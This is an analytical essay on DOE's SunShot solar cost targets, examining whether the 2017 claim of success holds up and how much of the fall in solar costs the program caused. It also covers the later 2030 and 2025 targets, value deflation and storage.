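SunShot had two targets for large plants, a dollar per watt and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, both set when a dollar bought more. Consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2010 and early 2017. Fu and colleagues also modeled a plant with fixed modules, which gives eight figures to compare with the two targets:

| | Fixed modules | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cost per watt, 2017 dollars | $1.03 | $1.11 |
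| Installed cost per watt, 2010 dollars | $0.92 | $0.99 |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour, 2017 dollars | 6.1 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour, 2010 dollars | 5.5 cents | 5.0 cents |

In 2010 dollars, both plants meet both targets. In 2017 dollars, only the 5.6 cents does. Greentech Media reported that the average was "under $1 per watt", which is true only in 2010 dollars. (Fu and colleagues put the tracking plant at 97 cents in 2010 dollars rather than 99, because they adjusted installed costs by about 14% and electricity costs by about 12%.)

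DOE reasonably chose the stricter standard for the utility-scale target because wholesale electricity prices had been flat or falling since 2010. It left that target at 6 cents but raised the rooftop targets with inflation.

The choice of plant helped DOE, however. The laboratory used fixed modules for its utility-scale benchmark up to 2015 and trackers from 2016. Most developers were using trackers by then, so the change made the benchmark more realistic. But DOE had defined the dollar-per-watt target for fixed modules, and the fixed plant came to 6.1 cents, just above the 6-cent target. DOE could still have rounded that down to 6, but its claim to have met the target three years early would have seemed less secure.

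### What real plants cost

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collect prices from company filings, government databases and developers. *Empirical Trends in Project Technology, Cost, Performance, and PPA Pricing* (Bolinger and Seel 2018) uses prices for 76 plants completed in 2017, about half of that year's total. The median was $1.56 per watt DC ($2.00 per watt AC) in 2017 dollars, 41% more than the benchmark for a plant with trackers. The cheapest plants cost around 60 cents per watt DC, and a fifth of the 76 cost about $1.30 or less.

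Much of the gap comes from timing. A plant completed in 2017 may have been built under a contract from several years earlier, at the prices of that time, while the benchmark assumes the builder buys everything at early 2017 prices. Module prices had fallen by 46% over the preceding year. The laboratory's benchmark for early 2016 was $1.54 per watt for a plant with trackers, almost exactly the cost of the median 2017 plant. Bolinger and Seel also found fairly good agreement between recorded prices and models once they accounted for timing.

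Real plants were also smaller. Of the 76 plants, 47 had a capacity of 5 to 20 megawatts AC, and only three had more than 100. Smaller plants cost more per watt because the developer spreads overhead over fewer watts and gets smaller discounts on parts. According to Fu and colleagues, a tracking plant of 37 megawatts, the average size in 2015, would have cost $1.25 per watt in early 2017 instead of $1.11.

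The recorded figures are often the prices buyers paid for finished plants, including whatever profit the developer could get. The benchmark includes a standard profit but leaves out the extra fees that developers commonly charge. These explanations overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. But timing and size seem enough to explain the gap without any error in the benchmark.

Real plants could have reached 6 cents despite a higher installed cost, because developers probably chose sites that were sunnier on average than Kansas City, and most of them used trackers. The Berkeley researchers calculated the LCOE of real plants, and the median for those completed in 2018 was 5.4 cents without the tax credit, according to pv magazine's *Utility scale solar power as cheap as 70¢ per watt* (2019).

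Contract prices were even lower. Most of the recent contracts that Bolinger and Seel examined were at or below 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a few were around 2 cents. But the sellers also received the 30% federal tax credit. With that credit, the benchmark plant in Kansas City would need a price of only 3.8 cents.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than DOE's: a developer who ordered a very large plant in early 2017 could expect to produce electricity for about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in average sunlight. The typical plant completed that year had cost much more per watt than the figure used in the model, but plants completed in 2018 produced electricity for less than 6 cents, two years before the 2020 deadline.

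### How easily the result could have changed

The benchmark passed by 0.4 cents. Small changes in the assumptions would have been enough to reverse the result:

| Change to the benchmark plant | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.6 |
| New York City sunlight | 6.1 |
| Average size, at $1.25 per watt | About 6.2 |
| Finance terms of 2010 | About 6.4 |
| Early 2016 instead of early 2017 | 7.2 |
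| Tariff proposed in 2017 | 7.6 to 8.1 |

The two figures marked "about" are rough estimates based on Fu and colleagues' inputs, with simplified taxes. For 2010, Fu and colleagues assumed that debt covered 34% of the cost at 5.5% interest and that owners earned a 7.4% return after inflation. Cheaper financing by 2017 accounts for most of a cent per kilowatt-hour of the fall in cost, roughly twice the margin by which the benchmark met the target.

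When DOE made its announcement, two solar manufacturers, Suniva and SolarWorld, were asking the federal government for a tariff on imported modules. Greentech Media reported an estimate by DOE researchers that the tariff would raise the price of a module from about 35 cents per watt to 78 cents, and the cost of a large plant from about $1 per watt to $1.38. That would add 2 to 2.5 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

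These numbers are slightly inconsistent, because the module would cost 43 cents more but the whole plant only 38 cents more. Fu and colleagues' inputs also suggest a smaller effect on the cost of electricity, perhaps 1.5 to 2 cents. Either way, the plant would have missed the target, even though solar technology would have been no worse.

President Trump imposed a smaller tariff in January 2018, starting at 30%. In the first quarter of that year, modules in the United States cost 53% more than the global average, according to NREL. NREL's next benchmark showed slightly higher costs for utility-scale plants and lower costs for both kinds of rooftop system (PowerPulse's *NREL Publishes Annual PV Costs Report; Sets Benchmark for PV-Plus-Energy-Storage Costs*). DOE had never said whether a target would still count as met if costs later rose above it.

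### The other markets

DOE reported its rooftop results alongside the success. It rounded the costs to 11 cents for commercial systems and 16 cents for home systems, against targets of 8 and 10. The unrounded figures, in 2017 dollars and for Kansas City, are:

| Market | Cost in early 2017 (cents per kilowatt-hour) | 2020 target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale PV | 5.6 | 6.0 | Met |
| Commercial PV | 11.3 | 7.8 | 45% above target |
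| Residential PV | 15.7 | 10.0 | 57% above target |
| Concentrating solar power | No figure announced | 6.0 | No claim of success |

Fu and colleagues describe commercial systems as 89% of the way to their target and home systems as 86%. For home systems, they divide the fall in cost so far, from 51.8 cents to 15.7, by the fall required, from 51.8 to 10. At 15.7 cents, electricity from home systems still cost over 50% more than DOE intended, a larger gap than the 86% figure suggests.

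The score also depends on the starting point. In 2012, DOE put the 2010 cost for a home system at 22 to 28 cents in 2010 dollars. Fu and colleagues later put it at 46 cents, after the laboratory had revised its assumptions about costs and finance. Starting from 25 cents, the middle of DOE's range, home systems would have been only 68% of the way to the target.

*Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) offers up to $62 million for new research on concentrating solar power but doesn't give the technology's current cost. Its target was also 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a reader could easily assume that every form of solar power had met it.

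Some sources list the targets as 5, 7 and 9 cents instead of 6, 8 and 10. The 7 and 9 are the original commercial and residential targets in 2010 dollars, which equal 7.8 and 10 cents in 2017 dollars. DOE added these two targets after the 6-cent goal and set them below retail electricity prices, according to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*. The 5 may come from the 2010 white paper, which equated a dollar per watt with 5 to 6 cents.

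Neither rooftop market had met its target by the deadline. The laboratory's benchmark for early 2020 was $2.71 per watt for home systems and $1.72 for commercial roofs, in 2019 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the targets were about $1.76 and $1.47. A large plant with trackers cost $1.01 per watt, below its adjusted target of $1.17.

### Utility-scale costs in 2025

By 2025, inflation mattered much more to the comparison. That June, the investment bank Lazard estimated that new utility-scale solar plants in the United States could produce electricity for 3.8 to 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour without subsidies. In 2010 dollars, that is about 2.6 to 5.3 cents. The whole range is below the original 6-cent target after adjusting for inflation, but without that adjustment the more expensive plants are above it.

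Lazard's range covers different sites and uses the bank's own finance terms, so it doesn't directly update the Kansas City figure or show whether the 2017 benchmark plant would cost more or less to build today. It does suggest that a good site now easily meets even the unadjusted target.

### What to specify in advance

DOE published its assumptions, which is why outsiders can check the claim at all. But it settled several of them after setting the target, and a program that is free to choose among eight figures will be tempted to announce the best one. Anyone setting a cost target should write down the following before the work starts:

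- **The evidence.** Say whether the test is a modeled cost or recorded prices, and who will do the calculation.
- **The product.** Fix the plant's size, or tie it to the average size of new plants, and say whether the type of mounting may change.
- **The place.** Name the site whose sunlight counts.
- **The money.** State the year of the dollars, the index for inflation, and whether the price is flat or rising. For dollars per watt, specify DC or AC.
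- **Outside conditions.** Hold finance terms constant, or publish a second figure that does. Decide how to treat subsidies and tariffs.
- **The finish.** Set the date, the rounding, and how long the cost must stay below the target.

For SunShot, a complete target might have looked like this:

> By the end of 2020, a new utility-scale plant that gets as much sun as Kansas City will produce electricity for 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour or less, in 2010 dollars and without subsidies. Each year, researchers outside the solar office will calculate this cost from the median recorded price of the previous year's plants, using 2010 finance terms and the mounting that gives the cheapest electricity. The program succeeds when the cost stays at or below 6.0 cents for two years in a row.

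This version of the target is less memorable than "a dollar a watt", and it would have delayed the announcement that the target was met. At the recorded price of $1.56 per watt, a plant completed in 2017 would have come out at about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

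## How much of the cost decline SunShot caused

The modeled cost of a large solar plant had fallen to SunShot's target by 2017, but that doesn't show that SunShot caused the decline. Module prices fell worldwide in those years, including in countries with no comparable research program. To measure SunShot's effect, one has to estimate what American plants would have cost without it.

The first big drop came too early for SunShot to have caused it. In slides from early 2012, the Department of Energy (DOE) puts the average spot price of a silicon module at $1.68 per watt in the last quarter of 2010 and $1.03 a year later. Module prices had to fall by $1.20 per watt from their 2010 level to reach the 50-cent target, and more than half of that drop happened in this one year. DOE published its first SunShot calls for proposals in April 2011 and took about 28 weeks on average to complete them,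 so most winners could start work only around late October, too late for any factory to put their results into production by December.

Many manufacturers may also have been selling at a loss. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a typical module cost $1.08 per watt to make in 2012, while the spot price that April was about 86 cents, both in 2015 dollars.

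### The failed silicon forecast

In 2010 Department of Energy (DOE) staff thought silicon modules were nearing the limit of how cheap they could get. The white paper calculated that they could reach about 73 cents per watt if manufacturers made cells close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, used much thinner wafers and stopped wasting silicon in sawing. Cadmium telluride modules might reach 63 cents, on assumptions DOE called optimistic. Neither was cheap enough, so staff concluded that a module costing 50 cents per watt would almost certainly have to be made without thick glass and with little purified silicon.

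The table compares the assumptions behind the 73 cents with what happened. The 2012 figures are from Kavlak and colleagues, the 2017 figures from the benchmark that DOE used to declare success, and the 2018 efficiency from *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019).

| | DOE's case for 73 cents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | About 24% (cells) | 17.5% in 2017, 19% in 2018 (modules) |
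| Wafer thickness | 80 microns | 180 microns in 2012 |
| Silicon lost in slicing | None | About half in 2012 |
| Silicon price per kilogram | $32 | $26 in 2012 |
| Module price per watt | 73 cents | 35 cents in March 2017 |

A module is slightly less efficient than its cells, but that explains only a little of the gap in the first row. Silicon became cheaper than DOE had assumed. The technical improvements fell well short, but modules still sold for less than half the price DOE had thought possible.

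DOE expected a typical silicon module in 2016 to be 17.4% efficient and to cost $1.05 per watt. The module in the early 2017 benchmark was 17.5% efficient but cost only $0.35 per watt. A square meter of module therefore cost $61 (175 watts × $0.35), a third of the $183 (174 watts × $1.05) that DOE had expected. DOE had forecast the efficiency almost exactly but had underestimated how cheaply factories could make each square meter.

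Two of DOE's other assumptions were wrong. Staff expected bigger factories and more efficient manufacturing to lower costs less as the technology matured, with the price of commodities such as glass setting a floor. They also underestimated how far profit margins could shrink. In 2010, those margins were larger than the entire price of a module in 2017.

### Where cheap modules came from

Minh Le, the former director of the solar office, gave VX News three main reasons for the fall in solar prices. The first was DOE's more than 30 years of research on cell efficiency, which had produced over half of the existing world records. The second was Germany's guaranteed price for solar power, which gave companies the confidence to build larger factories. The third was Asian manufacturing, where governments helped companies raise the money for those factories. Le said a factory that could make 100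 megawatts of modules a year was big in 2006, and ten times that was normal by 2017.

Only the first of Le's reasons is DOE's work, and most of that work came before SunShot.

*How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, by Gregory Nemet of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives a similar history of solar power in the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China. In *U.S. Policy for Clean Energy Innovation*, Nemet (2021) attributes cheap solar power to a sequence of policies in five countries. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon cell in 1954. Japan began subsidizing home systems on a large scale in the 1990s, and Germany created a much bigger market after 2000. Chinese companies then built most of the factories. The founder of Suntech, one of the first large Chinese manufacturers, had earned his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in Australia.

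Research can take decades to reach the market. In 1989, researchers at the same university described a cell design called PERC, which adds a layer to the back of the cell to reduce losses. About thirty years later, PERC modules had become cheaper to make than conventional ones and were the new industry standard, according to *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics*. If SunShot's own cell research takes as long, most of its effect on prices is still to come.

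Nemet (2019) groups nine causes of solar's success under three headings: creating the technology, building a market for it and making it cheap. A research program contributes most directly to the first, through scientific understanding, changing research priorities and knowledge that spreads between countries and industries. The other two include niche markets, lasting policy support, learning by doing and ever larger factories.

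Each step in this sequence depended on the ones before it. Chinese companies would probably not have built huge factories without German customers, and Germany could not have subsidized solar cells before they were invented. One could therefore say that each country was responsible for nearly all of the decline. Any split of the credit into shares that add up to 100% depends partly on the method used.

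### Dividing the credit

Kavlak and colleagues, who worked at MIT with DOE funding, made the most detailed division, for modules between 1980 and 2012. They started with an equation for the cost of a module:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × share of modules without defects)

Factory costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The three researchers assumed that a tenfold increase in plant size cuts these costs by 46% per module.

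Several changes lowered costs at the same time, so the savings credited to each depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a module costs $100 to make and produces 100 watts. Engineers double its output to 200 watts while the factory halves the cost of making it to $50, so the cost falls from $1 per watt to 25 cents. If the doubled output is counted first, it saves 50 cents per watt and the cheaper manufacturing saves 25. If the manufacturing is counted first, those amounts are reversed. The method that Kavlak and colleagues used credits each change with 37.5 cents.

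For a change that affects one part of the cost, the formula is:

contribution = (old cost − new cost) / ln(old cost / new cost) × ln(factor by which the change alone would cut the cost)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Between 2001 and 2012, factory costs fell from $2.33 to $0.38 per watt, so the first term is 1.95 / 1.81 = $1.08. A typical plant made 41 times as many modules in 2012 as in 2001, which alone would have cut factory costs by a factor of 2.7. Since ln 2.7 is 1.0, larger plants account for $1.08 of the $3.00 per watt decline in total module costs, or 36%.

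| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

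Larger plants became the biggest cause in the second period, shortly before DOE staff predicted that scale would matter less.

The researchers then assigned these changes to broader causes. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine work. Over the whole period, public and private research contributed 59%, economies of scale 22% and learning by doing 7%. *Cheaper solar PV is key to addressing climate change* (Wagner, 2021) reports from the same work that research contributed about 60% and scale about 20% before 2000, and that each contributed around 40% afterwards.

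Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the cost decline to policies that created demand for solar power, such as Germany's. They reasoned that a growing market had brought about the economies of scale (22% of the decline), the learning by doing (7%) and the private research. Public and private research together accounted for 59%, and with no data to separate them, they assumed that each contributed half. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, market policies would still account for about a third of the decline.

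This leaves roughly 30% for public research, in all countries over 32 years. The study doesn't measure SunShot's contribution, because it covers only modules and ends just as SunShot's first projects were starting. But it suggests that a program like SunShot could plausibly account for only part of that 30%, since DOE was one of many public funders of solar research.

These shares are approximate. They come from data for only three years (1980, 2001 and 2012) and an incomplete sample of companies. In 2006, Nemet credited plant size with 46% of the decline from 1980 to 2001, compared with the 8% in the table. Much of the difference arises because Nemet assumed that all costs fell as plants grew, while Kavlak and colleagues excluded the cost of materials. Sorting the changes into broader causes also requires judgment. For example, larger wafers count as research, although factory experience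 may have contributed to them.

### The case for SunShot

Le told VX News that, by DOE's extrapolation, the price would not have reached a dollar per watt without SunShot until "2025 at the earliest". He didn't explain the calculation, but DOE's old forecasts lead to similar dates. In the white paper, the price of a large plant falls from $3.40 per watt in 2010 to $2.20 in 2016 without a new program, or about 7% a year. At that rate, it would have reached a dollar in 2027. The fastest version of DOE's "evolutionary" path, with a price of $1.70 in 2020, leads to 2026.

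These forecasts were badly wrong about module prices, for reasons that mostly had nothing to do with SunShot. We can correct for this by replacing the white paper's forecast module price of $1.05 with the actual one. The early 2017 price of 35 cents is about 31 cents in 2010 dollars, so the forecast for a whole plant becomes $2.20 − $1.05 + $0.31 = $1.46. If the plant price had then fallen by 7% a year, it would have reached a dollar around 2022, several years before Le's date.

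The benchmark plant of early 2017 cost 99 cents per watt in 2010 dollars, still 47 cents less than the corrected forecast. That saving was in inverters, racks, labor and overhead, where an American program had a better chance of making a difference because the construction happened in the United States. But some of it comes from modeling a larger plant, since DOE's 2010 cost chart assumes 20 megawatts and the 2017 benchmark assumes 100. The laboratory estimated that shrinking the benchmark plant to 37 megawatts would have added 14 cents per watt. Inverters also became cheaper worldwide, and American builders gained experience as the federal tax credit enlarged their market, so SunShot can account for only part of the remaining saving.

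Other forecasts give little support to Le's date either. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, a paper from Imperial College London, reports that experts writing in the late 2000s generally expected modules to reach a dollar per watt by 2030. Richard Swanson, the founder of the solar company SunPower, was the exception. In 2006, five years before SunShot began, he correctly predicted that modules would fall below a dollar per watt by 2012.

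Comparing module prices with their long-run trend leaves somewhat more room for an effect from SunShot. Since the 1970s, prices had fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the world's total solar capacity. Capacity grew roughly eightfold between the end of 2010 and early 2017, which is three doublings, so the trend would have lowered module prices from $1.70 to 87 cents ($1.70 × 0.8³). They fell much further than that. SunShot could have contributed to the faster decline, but the acceleration began in 2011 and affected buyers everywhere. Chinese overproduction and shrinking margins fit that pattern better.

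Individual projects also provide evidence. Le pointed to work on common technical standards for connecting solar systems to the grid, which California and the federal government funded together and which is now in nearly every rooftop inverter. Its main benefit is a more stable grid, however, and it doesn't explain why plants became cheaper. SunShot may also have helped improve cadmium telluride cells. DOE staff complained in 2012 that the cells' efficiency had barely improved in about ten years, and they set a goal of 23%. The American manufacturer First Solar raised the laboratory record from about 17% in 2011 to 22% in 2016. But First Solar paid for much of its own research, and the plant that DOE used to declare success in 2017 had silicon modules.

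DOE's solar funding competitions took an average of 56 weeks before 2011, twice as long as the first ones under SunShot. Faster competitions let researchers start sooner, but they can't explain solar prices in 2011 and 2012.

Le called SunShot a "call to arms to the solar industry", and a public target may have led companies to aim for lower costs than they would have otherwise. This is hard to test because a Chinese manufacturer selling to Germany, where the guaranteed price for solar power kept falling, already had to cut its costs.

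A formal impact evaluation would compare funded projects with similar ones that DOE didn't fund, but DOE rarely did one. According to Resources for the Future's *Tracking and Evaluation of Research, Development, and Demonstration Programs*, DOE completed 16 impact evaluations across all its programs between 2016 and 2021, compared with 156 process evaluations, which check how well a program is running. A national laboratory has tracked for decades which DOE-funded technologies reach the market. The version of its database that Resources for the Future obtained covered fields such as wind, vehicles and geothermal energy, but not solar.

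The think tank recommends following applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant. In one early SunShot competition, the Department of Energy received 99 full applications and made 18 awards. If it had tracked the patents, products and costs of the best rejected applicants for ten years, it could have estimated the effect of the grants. The matched comparison of SolSmart towns shows that such an estimate is possible, and that the effect may be smaller than hoped.

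On this evidence, SunShot had almost nothing to do with the collapse of module prices in 2011 and 2012 and probably played a small part in their later decline. It may have done more to lower the cost of building American plants, but by at most a few tens of cents per watt, even if nothing else helped.

### American factories

SunShot's second aim was to make American solar manufacturers competitive. The Department of Energy (DOE)'s 2012 slides list global competitiveness next to the cost target as a basic premise of the program. In 2010, the United States attracted 76% of the world's venture capital and private equity investment in solar, but only 9% of the $44 billion in loans and other debt, the kind of money that pays for large factories. DOE designed the SUNPATH program to help new companies get from a pilot line to their first commercial factory.

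DOE also hoped that new technology would give American companies an advantage over the Chinese manufacturers that dominated silicon modules. Several companies often made silicon modules in stages, while a single thin-film factory could turn glass and chemicals into finished modules. In the white paper, DOE suggested that a move to thin films would counter China's advantage and increase American exports.

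Instead, silicon became so cheap that it undercut the technologies meant to replace it. The American share of the world module market fell from 6% in 2010 to about 4% in 2011, while China's rose from 51% to about 56%. Le had come to DOE from Evergreen Solar, a Massachusetts manufacturer that later declared bankruptcy. He told Foehringer Merchant, in *Can a new SunShot push the US toward 100% clean energy?*, that the one-dollar target had shocked him because an American-made module alone cost more than that. Suniva, one of the two companies that asked for a tariff in 2017, filed for bankruptcy that spring. First Solar survived and remains the main American success in thin films.

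The two aims also conflicted. Cheap imports helped DOE reach its cost target but drove American manufacturers out of business, and the tariffs meant to protect those manufacturers made solar plants more expensive. American module production grew quickly after 2022, when Congress created a tax credit for every watt made in the country. SunShot never had the money or the authority to offer such a production subsidy.

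## Setting new targets after early success

A research program that reaches its numerical target can stop, set a stricter target, or start measuring something else. Stopping makes sense when the target was the whole purpose, as with the Moon landing. But DOE wanted solar power to be cheap enough that people would choose it for its price, and in 2016 solar supplied only about 1% of American electricity. DOE set a lower cost target and added goals that cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure.

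The Department of Energy set new, lower cost targets for 2030 on November 14, 2016, ten months before it claimed success for large plants. At the time, large plants produced electricity for about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost had fallen from 28 cents in 2010, which was 21 of the 22 cents needed to reach the 2020 target. *Energy Department Announces More than 90% Achievement of 2020 SunShot Goal* (2016) reported this progress along with the new targets.

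### The 2030 goals

The targets are in cents per kilowatt-hour, for average American sunlight and without subsidies:

| Market | 2016 cost | 2020 target | 2030 target | Cut needed from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale | 7 | 6 | 3 | 57% |
| Commercial | 13 | 8 | 4 | 69% |
| Residential | 18 | 10 | 5 | 72% |

Each 2030 target is half the 2020 target, just as each 2020 target was a quarter of its 2010 benchmark. Halving all three targets meant the largest absolute cuts for the rooftop markets, which were furthest behind. DOE said both rooftop markets were on track to meet their 2020 targets, but they missed them.

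The target of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour also had an economic reason. A solar plant at 6 cents could compete with other new power plants, but a utility that already owns a gas plant will keep running it as long as the fuel costs less than buying solar power. At the gas price Chu used in 2012, that fuel costs about 3 cents. According to the Department of Energy's *The SunShot 2030 Goals*, solar at 3 cents would undercut the running costs of most existing power plants.

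DOE then worked out one way for a 100-megawatt plant with trackers to get from 7 cents to 3:

| Change | Saving (cents per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| Module price falls from 65 to 30 cents per watt | 1.2 |
| Other hardware and soft costs fall from 85 to 55 cents per watt | 1.0 |
| Plant lasts 50 years instead of 30 and loses 0.2% of its output a year instead of 0.75% | 1.1 |
| Upkeep falls from $14 to $4 per kilowatt per year | 0.7 |
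| Total | 4.0 |

Almost half of the saving comes from durability and upkeep, which a target in dollars per watt leaves out. DOE assumed a 7% cost of capital and 2.5% inflation, which gives a real cost of capital of about 4.4% a year. At that rate, paying off $1,000 of construction cost takes $61 a year over 30 years, but only $50 a year over 50 years.

The spot price had already dropped to 35 cents when DOE published this calculation in August 2017, so most of the module saving had already occurred. By contrast, researchers can't confirm the durability saving by 2030, because no new module will have run for 50 years by then. They would have to estimate its life from laboratory stress tests and a few years outdoors, so a program could claim more than a quarter of the improvement based on a forecast.

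DOE offered the calculation as an example and said that more progress in one area could make up for less in another. Cheaper finance would also help. The 3-cent target corresponded to about 2 cents in Daggett, in the California desert, and 4 cents in Seattle.

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory modeled the effects of meeting the new goals. Solar's share of the country's electricity in 2030 and beyond would be more than double what it would be if costs met only the 2020 goals. With cheap storage as well, solar could supply 50% by 2050. The modelers changed their assumptions only for solar and storage, so cheaper gas or nuclear power would lower these shares.

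DOE set two targets for concentrating solar power, depending on when a plant delivers its electricity. The target is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a plant that can store at least 12 hours of heat and run day and night. It is 10 cents for a plant with up to 6 hours of storage that runs only when electricity is most valuable. The second target is higher because electricity can be worth more at 7 p.m. than at noon. DOE put 2017 costs at 10.3 cents for the first type of plant and 18.4 cents for the second.

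### Why additional solar power is worth less

Solar plants in the same region produce most of their electricity at the same time of day. As more are built, each new plant adds to a midday supply that is already plentiful, so its electricity is worth less. Energy researchers call this value deflation.

Suppose a small grid needs 100 megawatts at midday. The oldest of its three gas plants can supply 30 megawatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the next 40 megawatts at 5 cents, and the newest 30 megawatts at 3 cents. The grid operator uses the cheapest electricity first and pays every producer the price of the most expensive plant still running. Solar has no fuel cost, so the operator takes it before any gas.

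| Solar output at midday | Gas plants still running | Midday price |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 megawatts | All three | 8 cents |
| 30 to 69 megawatts | The two newer ones | 5 cents |
| 70 to 99 megawatts | The newest | 3 cents |
| 100 megawatts | None | 0 |

A solar plant that needs 6 cents to break even makes money at first. Once total solar output reaches 30 megawatts, the price falls to 5 cents and the same plant loses money, although it works as well as before. After sunset the gas plants all run again and the price returns to 8 cents, but the solar plant has nothing to sell.

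A real grid has more plants, so the price falls in smaller steps. The LCOE doesn't reflect this fall because it measures only what electricity costs to produce, not what it sells for. DOE's 6-cent target was therefore a reasonable test of competitiveness while solar was rare, but became a weaker one as solar spread.

### The argument for 25 cents per watt

In 2016, before DOE had set any target beyond 2020, Varun Sivaram and Shayle Kann argued in *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢ Per Watt by 2050* that SunShot's target of $1 per watt would not be enough. They wanted solar to supply nearly a third of the world's electricity by 2050, and estimated from earlier studies that value deflation would by then have cut the worth of solar power by roughly 70%. If a plant costing $1 per watt can compete when solar is rare, a plant built in 2050 could cost only about 30 cents per watt. They rounded this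 down to a target of 25 cents, fully installed, in 2016 dollars.

With the round numbers from the earlier LCOE example and an 18% capacity factor, a plant costing 25 cents per watt produces electricity for about 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The two doubted that the industry would meet the target by gradually improving silicon modules. Only the most optimistic forecasts for silicon came close, so they urged companies to invest in other materials, such as efficient coatings for buildings. They pointed to computer chips, where companies had kept up with Moore's law, a forecast of steady doubling, for about fifty years. They also credited a research road map with helping American steelmakers cut their energy use per ton by 30% between 1997 and 2008, but didn't estimate how much steelmakers would have saved without it.

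Their arithmetic is sound if value deflation is as strong as they assumed. Their doubts about silicon deserve less weight, because DOE staff made a similar prediction in 2010 and silicon module prices then fell far below what the staff had thought possible.

### Storage and flexible demand

The main objection is that cheaper plants aren't the only way to deal with value deflation, and may not be the best one. In the small grid above, suppose solar output has reached 80 megawatts and the midday price is 3 cents. If batteries charge at 15 megawatts, the grid needs 115 megawatts, the 5-cent gas plant has to start up, and every solar plant earns 5 cents instead of 3. The battery owner can then sell the electricity in the evening at 8 cents. Customers who charge their cars at noon instead of at night raise the midday price in much the same way.

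Sivaram and Kann thought storage would be only a partial solution, because the grid would have to save electricity for other seasons as well as for the evening. They cited a study of California in which renewables supplied 30% of the electricity. If storage in 2030 were 80% cheaper than forecast, value deflation would be about a third less severe. Customers who responded strongly to hourly prices would reduce it by only 15%.

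Applying the storage figure to a deflation of 70% reduces it to 47%, so a plant could cost 53 cents per watt instead of 30. That 23-cent difference is two-thirds of what a module cost in early 2017. Flexible demand alone would allow about 40 cents. This calculation is rough because it applies results for one state's renewable power to solar worldwide, and it leaves out the cost of the batteries.

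Cheaper modules alone could not have met the 25-cent target, because the 2017 benchmark plant would have cost 76 cents per watt even with free modules. The case for putting storage ahead of module research is therefore strong, although cheaper racks, labor and permits would still be worth having.

### The change of focus in 2017

In September 2017, DOE announced that large plants had reached 6 cents and gave its solar research a new focus on the grid's reliability and resilience (its ability to withstand disruptions and recover from them). DOE offered most of the new money for concentrating solar power, which can store heat.

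This change didn't match the budget request for fiscal 2018, in which the administration had asked for deep cuts to both concentrating solar power and systems integration, the subprogram that dealt with the grid. Congress later refused to make those cuts.

The new aims were also vaguer than the old one. The Department of Energy's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade* lists a more flexible grid, shorter project times, wider access to solar power and a more accurate account of its value, all without numbers or dates. Storage has a figure, $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity for an eight-hour battery by 2040, but DOE used it as an assumption in modeling how far solar could spread. DOE's only firm targets were still for cost, although it had recognized that there were now other obstacles.

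### The faster schedule of 2021

On March 25, 2021, the Department of Energy (DOE) moved its 3-cent target for large solar plants from 2030 to 2025 and set a 2-cent target for 2030. *DOE Announces Goal to Cut Solar Costs by More than Half* (2021) gives a starting cost of 4.6 cents. President Biden wanted all American electricity to come from clean sources by 2035, and DOE estimated that this could require installing solar up to five times faster.

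DOE derived the new schedule from this need. In its announcement video, the Department of Energy (2021) said solar was on track to reach 3 cents by 2025. That would have required costs to fall by about 9% a year, but between early 2017 and early 2021 they had fallen by roughly 5% a year, from 5.6 cents to 4.6. Physics Today's *The cost of solar energy production has plunged* (2021) reports that the decline had slowed markedly in the previous two years. "The easy wins are over," said Becca Jones-Albertus, who by then directed the solar office.

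According to Physics Today, DOE also lowered the target so that solar would be cheap enough to offset the cost of the batteries it would need to compete with natural gas. If solar power costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 3, a plant can spend a cent on storage without raising the total. In that sense, DOE combined the two positions by using cheaper plants to pay for storage. Its 2-cent target for 2030 was also close to what Sivaram and Kann's 25 cents per watt for 2050 implies.

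DOE announced nearly $128 million in funding with the new targets. The largest part, $40 million, went to 22 projects on perovskites, a family of materials that may yield efficient thin-film cells at very low cost. At the time, perovskite cells lasted only months. DOE offered $7 million for projects to extend the life of silicon systems from 30 years to 50, though the longer life accounted for more than a quarter of the saving in its 3-cent calculation.

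The 2030 targets for rooftop systems stayed at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for commercial systems and 5 cents for home systems. Commercial systems were at 9 cents and home systems at 12.8, both still above their 2020 targets. A DOE official told Physics Today that meeting the 2030 targets would be a challenge.

### Whether large plants reached 3 cents by 2025

New solar plants probably didn't meet DOE's target of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The investment bank Lazard estimated in 2025 that their power cost 3.8 to 7.8 cents, so even the cheapest plants were above the target. If the target is in 2017 dollars, like the goal it was based on, the comparable range is about 2.9 to 5.9 cents. The cheapest plants would then have just met it, but DOE had set the target for places with average sunlight, and the middle of the range is about 4.4 cents.

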